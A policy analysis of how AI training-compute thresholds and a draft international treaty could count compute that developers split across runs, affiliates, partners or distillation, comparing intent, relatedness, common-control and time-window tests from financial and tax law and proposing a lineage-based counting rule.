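A developer can also make a model more capable without further training by letting it use more compute on each task. The model can reason for longer, or try several solutions and choose among them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested frontier models with much larger compute allowances than standard evaluations use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the allowance changed both the models' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

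Critics of training thresholds can argue that a developer could train a model below the threshold and make up the difference with extra compute when the model runs. SB 53 would not count that extra compute, because it counts only compute used for training and later modifications. The EU's definition counts only compute used before deployment.

The institute's finding shows that a given model can do more with a larger allowance, but not how much training compute the allowance can replace. Some tasks may be beyond a weaker model however long it runs. A developer pays for training once, but somebody has to pay for the extra reasoning on every task.

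Adding the compute used to run a model to its training total would not solve the problem. A 400-billion-parameter model that uses a million tokens on a task performs about 8×10^17 operations, so fifty million such tasks would use as much compute as a training run of 4×10^25 operations. The total across all tasks would mostly measure how many customers the model had, and the compute for any single task would be far below any training threshold.

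The two kinds of compute can overlap. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. If the answers stay private, the EU guidelines count the operations that produced them, including those used to generate the rejected answers. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a California developer could argue that only the training on those answers counts.

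## Proposed controls: a treaty cap and reports from cloud providers

The AI laws in force rely on developers to count their own compute and report it honestly. Two proposals would also help detect undeclared training. A draft treaty would put almost all AI chips under international inspection, and a detection method would help cloud providers, which rent out computing power, notice when a customer has split up a large training job.

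### A draft treaty to cap training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. They believe that such an AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that administers the limits. In both the original paper and the July 2026 conference version, they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

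The draft caps any training run at 10^24 FLOP and "post-training" at 10^23 FLOP. Post-training includes fine-tuning and any further training of a model that predates the treaty. Developers need not report runs of 10^22 FLOP or less. They must report larger runs in advance and submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each of these larger runs in writing, at the training site, before it starts.

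The higher cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The estimate they use puts that reduction at about a factor of three each year. The lower cap deals with large older models whose weights are already public. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they could stop people from training the models much further.

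The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council of leading states approved it.

### How the draft counts runs, sites and owners

The caps apply to each training run, and no clause requires inspectors to add successive runs together. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

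Each piece of the three-piece project from the first section is 40 times the treaty's main cap. A project a hundredth of that size would use 1.2×10^24 FLOP in three runs of 4×10^23, each at 40 per cent of the cap, but the developer would probably still break the rules. The draft defines pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters on large datasets, and post-training as any run after that. If the second and third runs are post-training, each is four times the lower post-training cap. If all three are pre-training, they look more like one run of 1.2×10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the main cap.

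The authors' commentary weakens this argument a little by describing the lower cap as intended for models that predate the treaty, but the article itself covers any post-training run.

The lack of a rule for adding runs together matters more when the later runs are small. A run of 9×10^23 FLOP followed by five of 9×10^22 totals 1.35×10^24, although each is below its cap. Inspectors would have to approve all six runs, and they could demand copies of the model between runs and refuse permission for the next one. But the treaty sets no cap on the total, and the developer could say that it had respected every limit. The EU guidelines avoid this problem by counting the compute used to produce a run's starting weights as part of that run's compute.

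The draft adds up hardware much more thoroughly. Governments must register every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if their owners have networked them to work on the same jobs. The last condition is a relatedness test that ignores distance, unlike the US rule on factory emissions, so chips in two cities would form one cluster if they trained a model together.

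Ownership does not affect the count either. If two companies each keep ten H100s in the same building, the chips count as one cluster of twenty, and nobody has to investigate whether one company controls the other. The owners may keep their chips, but only in a facility that inspectors can visit. Each government is responsible for finding the clusters on its territory and preventing prohibited training by anyone there.

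The draft adds an intent test for hardware. Governments promise not to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade registration, and owners may not move unregistered chips between sites to defeat monitoring. The draft contains no similar promise about dividing training runs, though it restricts research into training methods designed to evade the compute limits. It also presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to argue about motive.

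The limit on chips partly makes up for the lack of a rule on runs. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Dividing the work into more runs would not make the chips any faster. Several small clusters that cooperated would count as one large cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were cooperating.

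### Detecting split jobs in cloud records

Developers that rent chips leave records with their cloud provider. Seferis and Fist argue that these records are enough to detect "compute structuring", a name they base on the splitting of cash transactions.

Their argument has five assumptions. Fewer than ten cloud providers can train the most advanced models, because the equipment is expensive. The providers can record how many chips a job uses, how long it runs and how much data passes between machines, without reading the customer's code. They check who their customers are. They report large jobs to one another or to a central authority, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a slower project would be out of date before it finished.

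The assumption about records is the safest, since providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. Identity checks are an older proposal. Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), urged the US government to make providers check large customers, keep records and report high-risk ones. President Biden's now-revoked executive order required a basic version for foreign customers. Shared reporting is the most doubtful assumption. Seferis and Fist say it exists only in part, and the main obstacle is getting the United States, the EU and China to cooperate.

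The method first sorts each customer's jobs. If the customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider checks the total number of operations, the number of operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It counts the job as training if it exceeds set limits on all three measures, counts it as possible training if it exceeds only one or two, and ignores it if it exceeds none.

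The limit on total operations is deliberately low because a job far below the legal threshold may be part of something larger. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the authors suggest sorting jobs at 10^24. They also argue that disguising a job does not help the customer, because extra activity can make training look like something else but cannot reduce the operations or connections that the training needs.

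The provider then adds up the compute used by jobs that count as training or possible training. It totals jobs that run one after another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange large amounts of data, and both kinds together. If any total reaches the legal threshold, the customer goes on a list for inspection. So does a customer whose average computing speed would be enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years.

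Simultaneous jobs count as related if they exchange data, but the provider adds successive jobs together automatically, whether or not one job used the weights from another.

### The three-piece project under this method

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s and runs them at half their peak speed. The chips perform about 4.9×10^18 operations per second, so each piece of 4×10^25 operations takes 94 days. The provider classifies each piece as training. The combined total is 8×10^25 after the second piece and passes 10^26 halfway through the third.

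The test of speed would flag the developer much sooner. Training a 10^26 model in three years requires an average of

10^26 ÷ (9.5×10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.1×10^18 operations per second

The developer works at more than four times that speed during the first piece, so it is on the inspection list before there is a second piece to add. This is the method's best feature, because splitting a project into successive jobs lowers the figure for each job but not the speed of the work. A developer that slowed down enough to stay off the list would need years to finish.

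Identifying the whole project is harder when the pieces belong to different customers:

| How the customers divide 1.2×10^26 FLOP | What the method adds together | Does the sum pass 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| One customer runs three successive jobs with one provider | All three jobs | Yes |
| One customer runs them with three providers | All three, if the providers share reports and recognise the customer | Yes, with shared reports |
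| Three subsidiaries of one group run one job each | Each subsidiary's own job | Only if identity checks reveal the common owner |
| Three independent organisations train one model together | Each organisation's own job | No |
| One customer trains three unrelated models | All three jobs | Yes, although nobody has split anything |

The speed test might still flag each subsidiary or organisation separately. An inspector would then find a job of 4×10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and would need a reason to connect it with the others.

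Identity checks could supply that reason for the three subsidiaries. A provider would see three customers if it asked only for a name and a payment card, but asking who ultimately owns each company would give it the information for a common control test. Independent organisations have no common owner, but their jobs do exchange data. Seferis and Fist's procedure looks for exchanges among one customer's jobs, so a central authority would have to extend the search to jobs run by different customers.

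The written procedure also needs to cover finished jobs. Its inputs include only jobs that are running or already booked, while the accompanying explanation refers to all of a customer's jobs. Providers would have to keep records of finished jobs to add up successive pieces reliably.

### Innocent heavy users

Seferis and Fist prefer a needless inspection to a missed training run. They think needless inspections are acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training. However, their speed test would also catch companies that are not training anything. About 2,100 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach the test's 1.1×10^18 operations per second, and a company could easily use that many to answer questions with a finished model.

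The sum of successive jobs has a similar problem because it has no time limit. A large customer that keeps renting chips for possible training will eventually pass 10^26, even if it trains a new and unrelated model every few months. The 18-month assumption could provide a counting window, but the procedure does not use it that way.

How often this would happen is unknown. The paper argues from assumptions and does not test the method on a provider's records. It notes that public collections of cloud records are not representative of frontier training, so even the sorting step needs more research.

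A false alarm can do little harm if it leads only to questions. A customer that trained three separate models could show them to the inspector. The harm would be greater if officials treated the alarm as proof, as US tax agents did when they seized bank accounts because of a pattern of deposits.

The authors admit that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model almost independently, exchanging hardly any data. They considered this unproven because the experiments they knew of used models of at most a billion parameters. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that training spread over small sites is more feasible than assumed in these schemes.

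### Checking declared and undeclared runs

A regulator has to deal with developers that underreport their compute and developers that report nothing. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines ways to detect each.

For a declared run, the regulator can ask for two estimates of the compute, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters and tokens. Estimates made in good faith may differ by a factor of two, but a factor of more than ten would suggest a false report. The regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity used. Comparing these estimates can expose a false figure, but it does not reveal splitting, because the figure for each piece can be accurate.

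A regulator could also estimate a model's pre-training compute from its performance, which tends to improve predictably as that compute increases. This would be more useful against splitting, because a model trained in three pieces performs like one trained with the full amount of compute at once. But a developer with unusually efficient methods would appear to have under-reported its compute, so the estimate could only justify further questions.

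Cloud records are a more direct check, although they usually give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Erben and colleagues accept that a determined developer might avoid this check by dividing its work among providers. The records are also less trustworthy if the developer and the provider belong to the same company. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or would have to invite developers to volunteer their providers' records.

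The study discusses two ways to find undeclared runs, without recommending a particular scheme. Cloud providers could check the corporate structure and ultimate owners of their large customers. Regulators could also map large chip clusters, using public announcements, compulsory reports by owners and sales records from chip vendors. They could add satellite images and energy data, though the authors would reserve such intrusive monitoring mainly for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

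A registry of chips lets officials compare how much computation a developer could have done with how much it declared. If a company runs 10,000 H100s at half speed for 281 days, they perform 1.2×10^26 operations. If the company has declared only a single run of 4×10^25, two thirds of that capacity is unexplained. The company may have used the rest to serve customers, but an inspector would know to ask about it. The comparison also works for companies that own their chips and so don't appear in a cloud provider's list of customers.

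A registry can only support this comparison if it covers enough chips. Biden's executive order required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. The draft treaty would start at just over 16. Scher and colleagues would look for the largest clusters first:

| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering such clusters |
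|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | First day |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | First day |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadline comes before or at about the time the cluster could first reach the cap. The largest clusters could reach it within hours, so inspectors would need to be present on the first day.

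Clusters of more than 10,000 chips are hard to hide because satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat. The authors are unsure whether governments could easily find clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find smaller clusters, officials would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians and undercover operations against illegal dealers. Sales records have gaps, partly because of smuggling, which the authors estimate has already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

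*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to improve, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. It cites Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over the whole infrastructure. This is a serious objection to searching for large buildings, but a weaker one to tracking chips from the factory, because a developer that spreads its chips over many sites must still obtain them. Rahman's recommendations include chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and limits on a cluster's memory and computing power.

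### Whistleblowers and inspections

Chip records can show how much computing took place, but they may not show that three jobs produced one model, which an engineer who worked on the project would know. The draft treaty protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent them from reporting, and offers them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on other governments, but only somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory. In the EU, a directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether it is enough.

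To follow up a tip, the treaty's council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the request. The council could order up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But it must agree unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the draft gives both countries all the information that the technical body collects and lets each run its own intelligence effort. If one found signs of a hidden project in the other, it could present the evidence and impose sanctions even if the other blocked an inspection.

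## Which tests would catch divided training compute

In every field described so far, regulators had to decide what to add up, what they would have to prove and when to step in.

| Rule | What officials count | Test | Who must prove what | Remedy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reports | A customer's cash in one business day | Counting window | The bank adds up what it knows about, whatever the motive | A report to the government | Deposits on different days or at different banks stay separate |
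| US ban on structuring cash | Cash transactions of any size, over any period | Intent | Prosecutors: the customer knew of the report and meant to evade it | Prison, or loss of the money | Agents infer a purpose from the deposits and seize honest takings |
| US merger filings | What the buyer and the companies it controls hold in the target | Common control, with a 180-day window for assets | The buyer must count and file | A waiting period, with penalties for skipping it | A partnership in which nobody holds half escapes |
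| Rule 801.90 | The substance of the deal | Intent | The agencies: a purpose of avoiding the filing, and a reportable deal underneath | Civil penalties | The agencies usually act after the deal is done |
| EU mergers | Turnover of the businesses sold | Two-year window, and relatedness | The Commission: the dates and parties, or interdependence | Review before the deal, and fines | A buyer can wait until the window has passed |
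| US step-transaction doctrine | Steps in a series | Mostly relatedness | The IRS or the taxpayer: the steps belong together under one of three tests | Recalculated tax | Similar deals get different results |
| Article 14 on building sites | Time on site | Relatedness and common control, with a minimum size | Officials: one site, connected work and closely related companies | Tax on the profits | Short visits by affiliates go uncounted |
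| UK VAT directions | Turnover | Relatedness | Officials: close links and an artificial separation | VAT from the date of the direction | The owners keep what they saved earlier |
| US air permits | Tons of pollution a year | Common control and distance for sites, relatedness for projects | Officials: one company can dictate the other's decisions, or the projects are substantially related | A permit before construction | Plants that depend on each other count separately if their owners are independent |
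| EU guidelines on AI models | FLOP that went into a model | Relatedness | The provider must estimate its total and report it | Notification, safety duties and fines | Several modifiers can pass the threshold with nobody responsible |
| Draft AI treaty | FLOP in each training run | None between runs | The developer must get approval first | Refusal, or an order to pause | Small successive runs can exceed the cap in total |

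Officials who had to prove a motive tended to act late and on uncertain evidence. Officials who applied a fixed numerical limit could act sooner, but people arranged their affairs to stay just within it. Officials did better when documents recorded how the pieces were connected, as with the agreements that would eventually give Beazer its partners' shares.

No court or regulator has yet applied the four tests to divided training, so the results below are an argument by analogy. They assume a limit of 10^26 FLOP and the simplest form of each test. Two runs are related if one used weights or private data that the other produced, and the counting window covers everything one developer trains within twelve months.

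### A developer that stops and resumes

A developer trains a model with 4×10^25 FLOP, stops, and continues from the saved weights in two more runs of the same size. Training the finished model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP in total, so the limit should apply to it.

An intent test works badly here because staged training is ordinary practice. A developer may stop because chips fail, money runs out, or its engineers want to examine the model before paying for more training. A schedule written in advance would prove that the developer planned three runs, but not why it planned three instead of one. Few companies will reveal their purpose as openly as Ratzlaf, who told a casino that he did not want a report.

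A relatedness test works well for training because each run starts from the file of weights that the previous run produced. If an inspector compares the file one run produced with the file the next run started from and they match, the runs are connected, whatever anyone intended. Officials who decide whether two factory projects are "substantially related" have no evidence this objective.

The common control test would also catch the split, since one developer did all the work. The twelve-month counting window would catch it only if the runs were close together. On 10,000 H100s at half speed, the three runs take 281 days back to back, which fits within the window. If the developer waits four months between runs, no twelve-month period contains more than 8×10^25 FLOP, and the whole project still takes only about 17 months. Seferis and Fist think a frontier developer would accept up to 18.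 A legislator could lengthen the window, but each added month would also bring in more unrelated work.

### Repeated fine-tuning

Suppose the developer calls the first run pre-training and the next two fine-tuning, one to make the model better at writing code and the other to make it better at scientific problems. It sells the model after each stage. Training the weights has still taken 1.2×10^26 FLOP in total, so the result should be the same.

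The developer now has a good commercial reason for each run, which makes the intent test even harder to meet. That reason could also defeat the mutual interdependence test, which tax courts use to decide whether steps are related. Judges ask whether a step would have been fruitless without the others, and every version of this model earned money by itself. For training compute, inherited weights are a better sign that runs are related, because the third version contains the training of the first whether or not the first was useful on its own.

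If every inherited weight counts, however, the rule needs a minimum size. A run of 10^21 FLOP to correct a fault adds a thousandth of one per cent of the limit, and officials would learn nothing useful from a new report after each such run. The minimum should apply to the sum of a developer's additions, not to each one. Otherwise a developer could make a hundred additions of slightly less than 10^24 FLOP each, almost 10^26 in total, and none of them would be counted.

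### A parent and its subsidiary

A parent company trains the first two pieces and gives the weights to a subsidiary, which trains the third. The parent has used 8×10^25 FLOP and the subsidiary 4×10^25.

The relatedness test connects the three pieces because the weights passed from one company to the other, but it does not establish which company is responsible. The parent can say that it stopped below the limit, and the subsidiary can say that it did only a third of the work. A common control test solves this by treating the two as one developer. It also lets officials act earlier, since they can count the subsidiary's planned run toward the combined total before the subsidiary receives any weights.

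A window that covers one company at a time would miss this case, so a legislator would have to extend it to affiliates. Proving intent would again be difficult, because corporate groups set up subsidiaries for many reasons, including tax and liability.

Used alone, the common control test adds together compute from unrelated runs. If a holding company owns two laboratories that train unrelated models with 6×10^25 FLOP each, the group's total is 1.2×10^26, though neither model is near the limit. Officials can therefore use ownership to decide whose runs to examine, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of those runs belong together.

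### Independent firms that combine their weights

Three firms with different owners each train a copy of the same model with 4×10^25 FLOP, then average the weights. If they agreed to do this, they have carried out one project and the limit should apply to it.

A common control test fails because no firm directs another, as a test based on ownership percentages failed with Beazer's partnership. The counting window also fails, because each firm's own total is below the limit. An intent test might succeed if the agreement mentions the limit, but the firms can truthfully say they wanted to share the cost.

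A relatedness test links the three firms' training runs only once the firms combine the weights. Until then there are three separate models, all below the limit. Averaging three copies of a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2×10^12 operations, which an H100 at full speed could perform in about a thousandth of a second. An official who monitors large jobs would not notice this step, even though it takes the model past the limit.

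Firms that intend to share an expensive model will normally settle in advance who pays and who may use it. A regulator could require them to declare such agreements, so that it could add up their planned runs before training begins.

Adding the full amounts may overstate what the firms gain, since models averaged once at the end may improve less than a model trained jointly throughout. Seferis and Fist mention a related method, in which developers train specialised parts of a model separately and then join them with final fine-tuning. They say nobody knows whether it would work at frontier scale. The EU guidelines count the full amounts anyway, which is the safer choice while the gains are uncertain.

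### A model that learns from another firm's outputs

A firm trains a model with 2×10^25 FLOP, partly on answers it bought from another firm's model, which took 9×10^25 FLOP to train. Training the two models took 1.1×10^26 FLOP in total, but neither firm gave the other any weights.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for limits on AI compute, has the most complete version of counting by lineage and would count all of the divided training compute. Under its definition, a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, and a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model that supplied its training data.

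However, it produces some absurd totals. If a student trains a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a model that took 1.1×10^26 FLOP, the tiny model's total also exceeds the limit. Answers from popular models are also common online, so most new language models have probably learned from some of them.

A more sensible rule would depend on the relationship between the firms. If they agreed that one would train the large model and the other would learn from it, they divided one project and should count both parts. If the second firm was an ordinary customer, it should count only its own training and the operations that generated its private answers. For 2 trillion tokens from a 400-billion-parameter model, those operations come to 1.6×10^24, which would bring the customer's total to about 2.2×10^25. The firm that sold the answers remains responsible for its own model.

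The simple relatedness test would not separate the two cases, because both firms used private data from the larger model. The common control and counting window tests would miss both cases. Intent would again be hard to prove, since companies often distil models to make them cheaper to run.

Officials would also struggle to show from the models alone that one was trained on the other's outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a method that compares the tokens models choose in reply to test prompts. In an experiment with DeepSeek-V3 and 13 other models, the distilled models did not stand out clearly from other models by Chinese developers. A regulator would have to rely on contracts, invoices and the seller's records of use.

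### Unrelated experiments, and a stranger's fine-tuning

A laboratory runs 150 experiments in a year, each with 10^24 FLOP and each from fresh, random weights. Together they use 1.5×10^26 FLOP, but no model has used more than a hundredth of the limit. The common control test and the counting window would both wrongly treat the experiments as one large project. The relatedness test would correctly count them separately, because no weights or data pass between them.

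The European Commission leaves out compute that helps a later model only by teaching engineers how to train it. A critic could argue that these lessons make the experiments related to the next large model. Leaving them out still seems right, because the same lessons may improve every later model and there is no sensible way to divide the experiments' compute among those models.

A search for the best settings is harder to judge. Suppose the laboratory trains a hundred versions of one model and keeps the best. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes large searches of this kind in its definition of a training run. A test that counted only the compute behind inherited weights would exclude the 99 discarded versions. That is acceptable for a reporting threshold, because picking the best of a hundred small models still produces a small model.

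In the last case, which is the most common, someone downloads a published model that took 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with 10^21. The relatedness test puts the new version over the limit, even though this person added almost no compute and the original developer has already reported the model. The other three tests correctly exclude this person. A relatedness test is tolerable here only if it sets a minimum size for the added compute, as the EU's one-third rule does. The minimum should not exempt a company that adds 5×10^25 FLOP to a published model that took 8×10^25, because that company has built a model above the limit.

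| Situation | Should the pieces count together? | Intent | Relatedness | Common control | Twelve-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer stops and resumes | Yes | Seldom provable | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it waits |
| Repeated fine-tuning | Yes | Seldom provable | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it waits |
| Parent and subsidiary | Yes | Seldom provable | Yes | Yes | No, unless it covers affiliates |
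| Independent firms combine weights | Yes | Perhaps, from the agreement | Yes, but only once they combine them | No | No |
| Learning from another firm's outputs | Only if the firms act together | Seldom provable | Yes, even for an ordinary customer | No | No |
| Unrelated experiments | No | No | No | Yes, wrongly | Yes, wrongly |
| A stranger fine-tunes a published model | No | No | Yes, wrongly | No | No |

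### Counting before and during training

A tax office that miscounts can send a corrected bill years later, with interest, but a miscount of training compute is harder to remedy once the model is trained. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A court can order a developer to delete its copy, but cannot be certain that no other copy exists. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

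Merger officials faced a milder version of this problem when Canon paid Toshiba before they had reviewed the deal. The later penalty could not restore their chance to stop it. Under a compute cap, the forbidden model would still exist if a fine came only after training.

Disputes about motive are especially slow to resolve. Ratzlaf bought his checks in 1988, and the Supreme Court decided his case in 1994. According to Seferis and Fist, training a frontier model typically takes about 100 days. A court may punish a developer under an intent test, but the model would be several years old by the time the case ended.

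A regulator therefore needs a compute count before training starts. The EU's AI Act assumes this is possible, because developers have to plan large runs and allocate compute in advance. A developer could declare where the starting weights came from, how much compute went into training them, and how much it plans to add, including in any later stages.

The regulator also needs a running total of compute, since plans change. Before the third run of the three-piece project, an inspector would see that training the model has already used 8×10^25 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26, the developer has 2×10^25 left. If it asks for 4×10^25, the inspector can refuse, or approve half and stop the run after 47 days on the 10,000 H100s. Inspectors under the draft treaty could already refuse or pause a run, but they would also need the power to add up compute across runs.

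Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, which would make some of this counting unnecessary. Before a model is trained, though, an inspector can know how much compute the training will use but not what the model will be able to do.

Timing matters less for a reporting threshold. If a developer discovers late that it has passed the threshold, it can still report the model, test it and improve its security, provided it has not released the weights. One declaration before training and another before release would probably be enough.

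### A combined rule

The tests fail in different places, so a legislator could use each for the job it does best. A combined rule might have five parts:

1. A model's total includes every training run whose weights went into it, however long ago, and the compute that generated private training data for it.
2. A developer, its affiliates and any partners who have agreed to share weights or private outputs count as one developer. Their planned runs count from the date of the agreement.
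3. If one of them trained a model that supplied the private data, that model's total counts as well.
4. A person who starts from an outsider's model has no duties until his or her own additions exceed 1 per cent of the limit. Additions by affiliates and partners count towards that 1 per cent, and all additions stay in the model's total.
5. Officials may disregard an arrangement whose purpose is to avoid the count.

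The rule as a whole counts by model lineage. For a model m,

T(m) = sum of C(r) over every run r in the lineage of m

where C(r) is the compute of run r, including the generation of private data for it, and each run appears in the sum only once. That last condition matters when related models merge. Suppose that three partners start from the same base of 6×10^25 FLOP, add 10^25 each and average the results. The correct total is 9×10^25. Adding the totals of the three partners' models would count the base three times and give 2.1×10^26, more than twice the limit.

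Applied to the seven situations, the rule gives these results:

| Situation | Total for the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One developer stops and resumes | 1.2×10^26 | Over the limit, however long the developer waits |
| Repeated fine-tuning | 1.2×10^26 | Over the limit, whatever the developer calls the later runs |
| Parent and subsidiary | 1.2×10^26 | Over the limit, and the group is responsible |
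| Independent firms combine weights | 1.2×10^26 | Over the limit, and officials know when the firms sign the agreement |
| Learning from another firm's outputs | 1.1×10^26 for partners, 2.2×10^25 for an ordinary customer | Over the limit only for partners |
| Unrelated experiments | 10^24 for each model | Below the limit |
| A stranger fine-tunes a published model | 1.2×10^26, of which the stranger added 10^21 | No duties for the stranger |

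The 1 per cent figure is a judgement that follows the draft treaty, which leaves runs unmonitored up to a hundredth of its cap. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the minimum would be 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s would take about two years to perform. Legislators could choose a higher figure for a reporting threshold, because missing a case there does less harm. Unlike the 30-day minimum in Article 14, this minimum applies only after officials have added affiliates' contributions together.

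The third part would be too strict under a cap. A developer with a lawful model just below the limit could not distil it into a smaller version that is cheaper to run, because the two models' combined training compute would exceed the cap. Officials would need the power to exempt ordinary distillation of this kind. The draft treaty has a similar provision for activities that its technical body considers safe.

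The purpose clause is meant to catch arrangements that the other parts miss. Imagine a hundred companies that each add slightly less than 10^24 FLOP to one published model. Together they add almost 10^26 FLOP, but no company has any duties. If emails show that one of them recruited the others to avoid the limit, officials could treat them all as partners. If the companies acted independently, they would still have no duties. The clause would not affect a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below the limit, because there would be no hidden larger model.

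The rule also would not affect a developer that simply needs less compute, as Anthropic did for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

### Objections to counting by lineage

Developers of open models have the most obvious complaint, because anyone who builds on a large published model would inherit a large compute count from someone else's training. If that meant hiring a lawyer, many people would stop building on such models. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, hosts nearly three million model repositories, according to *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for tracing the ancestry of models (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

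The minimum size addresses most of this complaint, because few hobbyists or small companies could afford to use 10^24 FLOP. For those that do, a legislator could follow the European Commission, which limits a modifier's documentation to the changes it made and the new data it used. The remaining burden would fall on well-funded companies, which would have the same duties as a laboratory that trained the whole model itself.

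The objection that nobody knows where many models came from is harder to answer. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 60 per cent had no description or one with no useful information about their ancestry, and the study estimated that only about a fifth of all the models had their immediate parent listed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67 per cent of two million models had a description, but a description need not include a parent, and the site does not verify what people enter.

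The best reply is to make the developer prove its model's ancestry. A company about to use more than 10^24 FLOP should know which weights it is starting from. If it cannot document them, officials could presume that total compute is above a reporting threshold or, under a cap, refuse permission. Companies would then prefer documented models, which would give model publishers a reason to state their compute. The EU's fallback figure for unknown compute gives publishers much less reason to do so.

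Officials could check some claims about a model's origins against its weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, remove the patterns that independently trained models have in common and compare what is left. In their experiments with small models, the comparison separated every fine-tuned or compressed descendant from independent or distilled models. It also correctly identified three of ten public models as descendants of Llama 2 and the other seven as unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the parent in all 13 cases where a candidate was the true parent, and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. For some merged models, it could also estimate how much each parent had contributed.

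These methods need access to the weights, and they would miss a distilled model, which shows no inherited weights. Thakur and Khoury's comparison works only between models with the same number and width of layers, and it can show that two models are related but not which came first. A regulator would need to know the order, because a parent's compute belongs in its child's total, but not the other way round. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses this problem. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests chains of up to three ancestors, but its models have at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Bin Adil and Aamir also acknowledge that deliberate attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers once thought robust.

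A mistaken match could also do serious harm. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir no neutral party could rerun the analysis. They consider a false accusation the worst error a weight-comparison tool can make, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. A regulator with the right to inspect weights could act as the neutral party, but it should treat a match as a reason to ask for training records.

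Companies will also object that their compute totals are secret. When publishing Anthropic's training curve, Kaplan remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. A total reveals something about a company's budget and methods, and a lineage rule could force the company to disclose it to a competitor that builds on its weights.

However, only the regulator needs the figure. A company that supplies weights could report their total training compute directly to the regulator, which would tell the buyer how much it may add. In a notification under the EU's AI Act, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how it estimated it, which is far less than a competitor would need to copy the model. Secrecy is a stronger objection to a cap, because the draft treaty's inspectors would see a developer's code and data. The treaty requires supervised access and forbids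 inspectors to remove data from the site, but they would still remember what they had read.

Borders cause the greatest difficulty. If a developer trains two of its three pieces abroad, a local regulator may have no power to inspect them. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that divided work is also much harder to recognise across several cloud providers than within one.

A lineage rule has one advantage here, because it ties the count to the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a model on the EU market has the same duties wherever it is based, and the guidelines count the compute in the weights wherever the training took place. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU market but another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company becomes the provider. A regulator can therefore demand the full count as a condition of sale.

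That works for a threshold on commercial models, but not for a cap on models that a developer keeps to itself. Only the government of the country where the chips are can stop such a training run, so a cap needs a treaty. The governments would also have to count compute in the same way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether thresholds should include compute used after pre-training. The fine-tuned model in the second situation would total 1.2×10^26 FLOP in a country that counted this compute and 4×10^25 FLOP in one that did not.
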